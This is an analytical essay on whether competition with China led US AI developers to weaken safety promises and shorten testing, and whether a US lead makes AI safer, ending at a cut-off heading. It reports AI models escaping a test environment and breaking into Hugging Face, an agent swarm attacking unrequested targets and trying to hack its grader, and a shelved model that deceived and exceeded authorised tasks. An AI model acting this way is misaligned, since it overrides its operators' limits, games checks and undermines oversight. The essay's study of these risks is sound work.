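Since 2024, leading American developers have weakened several safety promises, and OpenAI has reportedly shortened some of its safety tests. Chinese competition may have contributed, but the evidence points more strongly to competition among American companies. When developers explain why they changed a promise, they usually refer to competitors in general, and their closest competitors are American.

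Nobody can directly observe how much safety work US companies would do if Chinese developers didn't exist, so it is hard to show that competition from China has reduced it. Even a simple fall in safety effort is hard to measure, because the companies have grown so fast. A company that doubles its safety staff while tripling its other research staff does more safety work than before but gives it a lower priority.

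Chinese models got far less attention in the United States before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so an earlier reduction in safety work probably had some other cause. The kind of safety work that was cut also helps identify the cause, because a company worried about China should cut protection of model weights last.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause if those safeguards weren't ready in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

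Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

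Anthropic did not name China or any other country in this argument. It was preparing for a situation in which careless competitors overtook it, and it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons. One was that test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic would have had both problems even without Chinese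 competitors.

Another reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate", to which competition with China probably contributed. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require every developer to adopt the strictest safeguards, but it wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The Trump administration justified that shift largely by the need to beat China, though it had other reasons to dislike regulation. Chinese competition may therefore have weakened Anthropic's promise through its effect on US policy, even if Anthropic had lost no customers to Chinese companies.

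The promise had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. That version dates from October 2024, three months before R1, so the alarm over DeepSeek can't explain the change.

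Anthropic still promises to delay developing and releasing what it calls a highly capable model in two situations. Such a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter to international security. Anthropic will delay if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match their safety measures.

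A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic is enough to release it from both promises. That competitor could be a Chinese company without a safety framework, but it could equally be xAI, which failed the AI Safety Index, so Anthropic would have the same excuse even if China had no AI industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still contained the promises about competitors.

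It is unclear how much safety effort was lost when Anthropic dropped the promise. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to think it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

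### Clauses about competitors at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in April 2025, three months after R1. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the public would already face the danger, so OpenAI's safeguards would do less to reduce it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a model has been released and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

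The clause's timing fits a reaction to DeepSeek better than its details do. It applies only to models with very dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help with making a known biological weapon. OpenAI wrote in the same document that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose such severe risks. R1 was comparable to a model that OpenAI had released the previous September, so it could hardly have triggered the clause. OpenAI may have been thinking about later Chinese models, but it wrote only of "another frontier AI model developer".

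Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to make tests for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks in its framework, and said it would address it through its rules for users. The 2025 revision weakened the framework in these ways but made it stricter on AI that improves itself, which got its own category. OpenAI would halt development of any model that could do AI research without people until it had worked out what safeguards the model needed.

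Meta doesn't need a clause like OpenAI's because, according to the excerpts that METR collected, it considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a free Chinese model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it, and Meta could release the model without changing its policy. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can't move that threshold. Competitors affect OpenAI's safeguards only if OpenAI invokes its clause, which it must do publicly.

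Google DeepMind similarly warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, some of them because of what competitors might do. A race could explain this pattern, but so could companies copying one another or finding that promises they made in 2023 were too expensive.

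### Protection against theft

If fear of China were behind these changes, companies should have kept their promises about securing model weights above all others, but Anthropic weakened its own. Its old policy committed it to eventually reaching a level of security that could stop a hostile government from stealing its weights. Version 3.0 made that level a recommendation for the whole industry instead.

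Anthropic had already narrowed its security promises once, in May 2025, when it decided that its current standard didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It explained that the main danger at the time came from large numbers of people getting round a model's refusals, which doesn't require stolen weights. The change also made the standard, which Anthropic put into effect that same month, easier to meet.

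Cost and difficulty explain these decisions better than competition with China does. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

More recently, fear of theft may even have increased safety effort. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, partly to protect the weights better. China is an obvious threat to those weights, though Anthropic would also want to keep them from criminals and American competitors.

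### Testing time

The best-documented reduction in testing was at OpenAI, although the evidence comes from unnamed insiders. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to test new models, compared with several months before. Some testers had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the competitors it named were Meta, Google and xAI, all American.

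The Decoder noted that that report came out only days before OpenAI's new framework. The framework contains a more innocent explanation. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning had let it improve and release models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies where necessary. Small, frequent updates may not each need six months of testing. But automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has thought to test for, and a new ability may bring new ones.

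By contrast, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six in October 2024. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put the number of tests ahead of their quality. That is plausible, and it shows why a count of tests or days can be a misleading measure of safety work.

The clearest sign of a Chinese model speeding up an American company is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A week after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI therefore intended to move faster because of DeepSeek, but Altman didn't say that it would test less to do so.

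OpenAI's next model also came out no earlier than planned. The company released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that outside safety testing was over and the model would be ready in about two weeks. Later releases may have come out earlier than planned, but outsiders don't know the original dates. The hurried testing that the Financial Times described came after R1, so DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, even though the newspaper's sources were talking about American companies.

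### Staff and computing power

OpenAI had broken a promise about safety resources well before DeepSeek released R1. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that computing power. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

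OpenAI was neglecting safety work eight months before DeepSeek became famous, when its main competitors were Google and Anthropic. Leike's complaint was about products, which suggests that managers were thinking more about customers and revenue than about China.

The most recent figures, from Anthropic, show an increase in safety and security staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These numbers are large, but they don't show what share of the company's researchers work on safety, or whether that share is higher than it was in 2023.

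Safety work can also become more productive without more people, an improvement that staff counts would miss. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. The system was meant to find at least as many weaknesses in Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them.

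No American developer has published consistent figures over several years for the staff, money and computing power it devotes to safety. Without such figures, it isn't possible to say whether safety effort across the industry has fallen since R1.

### What insiders say

Employees of these companies can see things that outsiders can't, but those who resign or lose their jobs are not a representative sample. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Nolan reports that Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, where more than 100 people wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

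Some other safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, Anthropic adds to the pressure on other American companies as well as being under pressure itself.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to the outside evaluator METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The three also feared that the company's messages about the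 dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. If the researchers are right, OpenAI has made outside testing harder, which would reduce safety work. But a company might discourage such contact to avoid embarrassment, protect commercial secrets or keep a launch on schedule, even if it had no Chinese competitors.

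David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The reported complaints are about how American companies behave, and it is hard to tell from them which competitors the managers feared.

Executives have been more explicit about China, but mostly when explaining why they won't stop developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says one reason not to halt development is the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first. But when he writes about companies lowering their safety standards, he blames "commercial competition", which he calls "very real". The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI's support for a possible slowdown depends on companies in both the United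 States and China agreeing to it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese developers were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would probably feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. Anthropic uses this prediction to argue for tighter export controls, which would hold back some of its competitors. The prediction may be right, but Anthropic gives no example of it having happened, so the paper doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else has already cut safety work because of China.

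### Delays in spite of competition

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is the strongest evidence on the other side. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

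Pressure from China was no weaker in September 2026. Chinese models had been catching up in hacking, and Moonshot and Z.ai had both released new models over the summer. If Chinese competition reliably made American companies cut corners on safety, they would have been unlikely to hold back a model then.

So other considerations must have outweighed it. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or strict new laws. The White House was also about to announce its accord with the leading developers. Waiting made commercial sense too, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

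The delay was also short, perhaps a month or two, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it has told the UN Security Council that it had slowed down before. These statements are weaker evidence than the shelved model, but they are consistent with it.

Anthropic's delay came two months later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

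Anthropic has waited longer in the past. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Anthropic had no product on the market until Claude launched in 2023. The shorter delay of six weeks doesn't show that Anthropic has become less cautious, because it postponed the start of training, while the earlier one held back a finished model. But Anthropic now has many more customers and investors who could be disappointed by a delay.

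### How much of the decline is due to China?

Probably a small part of it directly, and perhaps a larger part through American politics. Any percentage would be a guess.

Domestic competitors matter more from day to day, probably because they are closer behind. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

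US companies could respond more to a Chinese competitor that is far behind than to an American one close to them, because they fear a Chinese victory. But that fear appears mainly in arguments against regulation and against stopping AI development altogether, and much less in the reasons companies give for particular changes to their safety work. China's main effect may have been to make companies doubt that the US government would ever hold all of them to the same rules.

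Pressure from investors is the hardest to assess, because they fund companies partly to beat competitors, which makes it hard to separate from domestic competition. The one clear market reaction favoured caution. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after it announced its delay, though Nolan also reports rumours that weekend of a major breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption, which might have affected the price. A single morning's trading is poor evidence either way, and private investors may have pushed for speed long before Anthropic went public.

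Better data could settle much of this. The most useful would be the dates when each model finished training, when company and outside testers got access, and when the company released it. Researchers could then compare what American companies did after a strong Chinese release, such as R1 or Kimi K3, with what they did after a strong American one. If testing became shorter only after American launches, competition from China would explain little of the change. Figures for the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety since 2022 would show whether effort fell and, if so, whether the fall began before R1.

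Internal messages about launch dates would be the best evidence of motive, because they would show which competitor managers mentioned when they moved a release to an earlier date. Companies won't publish those messages willingly. But Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as its employees, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors. The evaluators or auditors could ask to see why a company shortened a test, and publish the answer without revealing how the model works.

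## Does a US lead over China make AI safer?

A lead over China would make AI safer if American developers spent the extra time on safety work, but nothing requires them to. People who want the United States to stay ahead also argue that democracies would use advanced AI better than an authoritarian government, and that China would negotiate more seriously if it were behind. A reader can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others.

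### Time to be careful

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Dario Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend perhaps six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. He admitted that the plan might be "futile".

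Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, sets a target of a 12-to-24-month US lead over China by 2028. The lead is now about half a year. Anthropic thinks the United States could reach the target by stopping Chinese developers from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives some reason to think the target is realistic. It estimates that having ten times the compute is worth one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, America's sevenfold advantage should be worth about 10 to 20 months. The actual lead may be shorter partly because Chinese engineering is good, which export controls would not change.

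How the United States gets its lead also matters. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30. If the Americans sped up by 12 months, their lead would grow from six months to 18, but the capability would arrive in 12 months instead of 24. Delaying the Chinese by 12 months would produce the same lead without bringing that date forward. Amodei made this point to ChinaTalk without the numbers, and it is why he prefers export controls to speeding up American development.

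The best objection to the claim that a US lead makes AI safer is that American developers' nearest competitors are other American companies. A company that is two years ahead of DeepSeek but two months ahead of OpenAI can slow down for only about two months before OpenAI catches up. Even in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, no American company slows down. The US lead is still growing, companies are releasing models that improve in leaps, and governments use the "breathing room" to set rules.

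Amodei replies that a law can bind every American company but not both the United States and China. A longer lead would also weaken the argument that safety rules would let China win, an argument he told ChinaTalk was "absolutely correct" about a country slowing down on its own. But his reply holds only if Congress passes such a law, and the United States still has no federal frontier safety law, though it has been ahead throughout.

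Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little about those dangers by studying those models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. A company can also spend part of a short lead on safety. In his 2025 example, the United States would spend a quarter of its lead this way. For a six-month lead, that would be about six weeks, which is how long Anthropic has postponed training its next model.

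### Whose values?

Anthropic argues that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang and to China's exports of surveillance technology. It also writes that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

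Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need strong cyber defences and drones, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can have the best language model and still be behind in robots, factories or energy. To use AI-driven drones in a war, it also needs minerals, components, engineers and trained units. Bauschard wants people who warn about a Chinese lead to name a specific gap, such as China being able to attack American infrastructure in ways that Americans couldn't detect or recover from.

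Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that new models change armies quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. His research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so even if China's models were nearly as good as America's, China wouldn't necessarily make better use of them.

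Software is the hardest case for these critics because people can use it without building a factory. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Ding concedes that this claim has some validity, since Chinese rules may require developers to share the flaws they find with the government, but he says it is unclear whom the rules cover. His comparison with electricity is also less reassuring if AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei wrote in September.

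A US lead does less to prevent repression inside China. Police there can use models two years out of date, and the surveillance in Xinjiang didn't depend on the world's best AI. Restricting chips might limit the scale of such surveillance, but it would do so whether or not American models were far ahead.

A model also does not always keep its original developer's values. ChinAI notes that Perplexity, an American AI company, offered its customers a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship trained out.

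Another objection is that a system nobody controls wouldn't serve anyone's values. Rendall and colleagues explain that a superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, for example by taking resources they need while pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. Bauschard thinks Amodei is inconsistent in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government.

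Amodei gives a partial answer in the passage that Bauschard quotes. He predicts that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that China could dominate democracies militarily if its projects avoided those risks. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. But American and Chinese developers differ less in how careful they are than in how much they publish. No American company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the AI Safety Index, and the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 were American. An American lead reduces the risk of losing control of AI only to the extent that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones.

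It wouldn't guarantee democratic use of AI either. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

### Bargaining from ahead

Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed if the United States has a large advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in June 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the economy of the country leading in AI could leave others far behind within a decade, as robots build more robot factories and make millions of missile interceptors. He wanted Washington to use that strength to set up an international safety regime.

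There is little sign so far that being behind makes China more cooperative. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that, as he understood it, American officials who had tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. Xi Jinping warned about loss of control in July 2026, when Chinese models were closer to the frontier.

A sudden American advance can get attention in China. After Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had a "fully automatic Gatling gun". But a government that feels behind may build up its own capabilities before it negotiates.

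China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips, computing power and models. That description of the strategy is accurate, since it depends on China agreeing to talk to a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

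Even if a lead helped Washington impose terms, China would still have to let others check that it was complying. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the UN's nuclear inspectors covered rivals as well as allies. Ding also argues that one proposed way of monitoring an agreement, having chips report how people use them, would be hard to arrange with a country that can't buy the chips.

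### What a push for dominance could provoke

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing China to superintelligence. One is that the United States could lose, since China has strong researchers and plenty of cheap energy. If the Chinese government isn't yet trying to build superintelligence first, an American push for dominance could lead it to start.

Another risk is war, which Rendall and colleagues think could begin in several ways:

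- Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win.
- A country that was losing ground might let machines make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system.
- A government might strike first if it feared that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down all its missiles.
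- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would make a crisis over the island more dangerous.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that either country might physically attack or hack the other's data centres if it thought its rival was close to AGI. Bauschard similarly argues that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

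Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

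The danger of war probably depends on what the leading country seems to want. A one-year US lead in commercial models threatens China much less than a project to make China's nuclear weapons useless. Anthropic says in a paper that AI competition has no finish line, which suggests the more modest aim. But it also describes an "overwhelming" American advantage as a deterrent, which Chinese planners are likely to notice.

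The remaining risk is loss of control. A race leaves less time for alignment research, draws money and staff away from it, and makes both countries more secretive. Officials might also accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if losing to a rival seemed worse. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

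Aschenbrenner argued that the leading country could "cash in" part of its lead to do more work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes Washington would make safety a priority and China would wait peacefully. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. That judgement is somewhat harsh after the White House Accord, though it contains no call to slow down.

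Some safety work does not depend on having a lead. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment for the same reason, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Amodei agrees at least in part, and told ChinaTalk that he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

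### Does cutting rules protect the lead?

People who oppose safety rules because of competition with China have to assume that a US lead will last, that the rules would slow US developers enough to matter, and that developing advanced AI first would improve security more than weak oversight would harm it. Abiri rejects all three in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

Abiri bases his view of how long a lead lasts on a popular chatbot ranking, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American AI companies attracted almost 12 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. Abiri attributes the change partly to falling costs, open research and people changing jobs. Percentages like these exaggerate the change. Measured in months, the United States has kept a lead for years,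 but it has stayed short despite the extra investment.

Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker, because most of it comes from other industries. IBM cut the time it takes to clear data for use by more than half after adopting common standards for recording where the data came from. Companies in a British financial regulator's supervised trial scheme got authorisation 40% faster. Neither case closely resembles holding back a finished AI model for testing. His example of drug regulation is even evidence against his claim. After reforms, the US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9, but an AI model review of that length would still last longer than America's lead over China.

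He concedes that badly designed rules can cause serious delays, and his Chinese examples show that the length of the delay depends heavily on the regulator. Baidu, the search company, waited about six months for approval of its ERNIE chatbot, but regulators approved most leading Chinese models within weeks once the paperwork was standard. The 30-day government review that Trump's June order made available to American developers would take up about a sixth of a six-month lead.

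Abiri is most persuasive on security. He wants governments to keep rules such as checks on synthetic DNA orders, tests of models for dangerous abilities, and labels that help people identify fake videos. Without them, a terrorist could misuse an American model even if China never caught up. But this is an argument against cutting rules, and a country could keep its rules while trying to stay ahead by restricting what China can buy.

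### Do chip controls feed the race?

Triolo thinks that restricting chips makes everyone less safe. He traces the policy to AI safety researchers who saw control of computing power as a way to stop anyone misusing AI. He writes in The Cairo Review that by 2022 American officials were applying the idea almost entirely to China. He argues that the controls disrupted the chip industry, led China to retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and made a global agreement on AI safety much less likely. He points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

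Anthropic argues that the export controls work. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that chips and the tools to make them are the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, a temporary advantage could be enough. Ding replies in ChinAI that AI may take a decade or more to change the balance of power. In that case, China would have its own chip industry by then, and Washington would have lost its leverage over Chinese developers.

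Triolo weakens his case by arguing both that the controls have failed to slow China much and that they could frighten Beijing into acting against Taiwan. Both could be true if Chinese leaders fear what the controls will do later, but that fear should fade if their companies keep up. He also wrote in 2025 that American policy would block progress on safety. Since then, Chinese officials have paid more attention to loss of control, even with most of the controls still in place, though the controls may have made an agreement with Washington harder to reach.

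American policy has been too inconsistent to test either side's theory properly. The US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, as Amodei had recommended, but later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200.

### Who gains commercially?

According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out after Amodei's September essay that Anthropic would benefit from the controls it recommends, because they hold back companies that sell cheaper models. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed rules for the whole industry. Ding suspects that few experts criticised the *2028* paper because many of them work for Anthropic or would like to.

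But Anthropic also gives up sales because of its position. Chhabra told senators that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to refuse service to businesses majority-owned by entities in restricted countries such as China, wherever those businesses are located.

Companies on the other side have at least as much at stake. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei's chips, and Abiri reports that new restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips, and a Chinese state newspaper gathered the researchers who criticised Amodei. Nearly everyone in this argument stands to gain or lose money, so their motives are little help in judging who is right.

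### When would a lead help?

To be useful, a lead has to last longer than the extra safety work takes, at the time when models are becoming dangerous. A two-year lead would allow long studies and perhaps a new law, while a six-month lead would allow a few weeks of delay. Faster progress makes it harder to judge whether a lead is long enough. If AI speeds up its own development, a six-month lead will mean a bigger difference in ability than it does today, but a four-month laboratory study will still take four months.

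The leader also has to keep its methods from spreading. Companies can protect model weights and block distillation, but researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied as undergraduates in China. A company could protect its lead better by keeping its best models to itself, but then the public would know less about the dangers, and a rival government might imagine something worse than the truth. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would let them check the company's safety work without making its methods public.

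Finally, a lead makes AI safer only if companies use it to be more careful, and a lead over China alone gives them little reason to. Even Anthropic's promise to delay a model if the company is clearly ahead applies only when it also leads OpenAI and Google. Washington has export controls but no law requiring every American developer to test its models thoroughly before release, and the buffer argument would look much stronger if it had both.

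## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow down moderately without losing its lead if it kept most of its advantage in compute. Ordinary safety rules cost so little that they barely affect the lead. Pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping, could shrink the lead much more. Whether the United States would stay ahead while pacing depends on how many chips each country has and how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

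### How pacing became a mainstream proposal

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Dario Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

Employees of the frontier companies had already raised the idea in a letter in July. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of that month (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*), and IFP, a Washington think tank, later counted over 1,300. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for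 pacing AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Many of the signatories are in charge of making models more capable. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Amodei, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading it, with some agents sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Sebastian Mallaby noted on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

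Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

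1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

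Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that evaluators had begun work. Puel calls the commitment modest, which is fair, because having evaluators observe a company doesn't slow its development. In the same essay, Amodei went further and asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

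### Who supported it?

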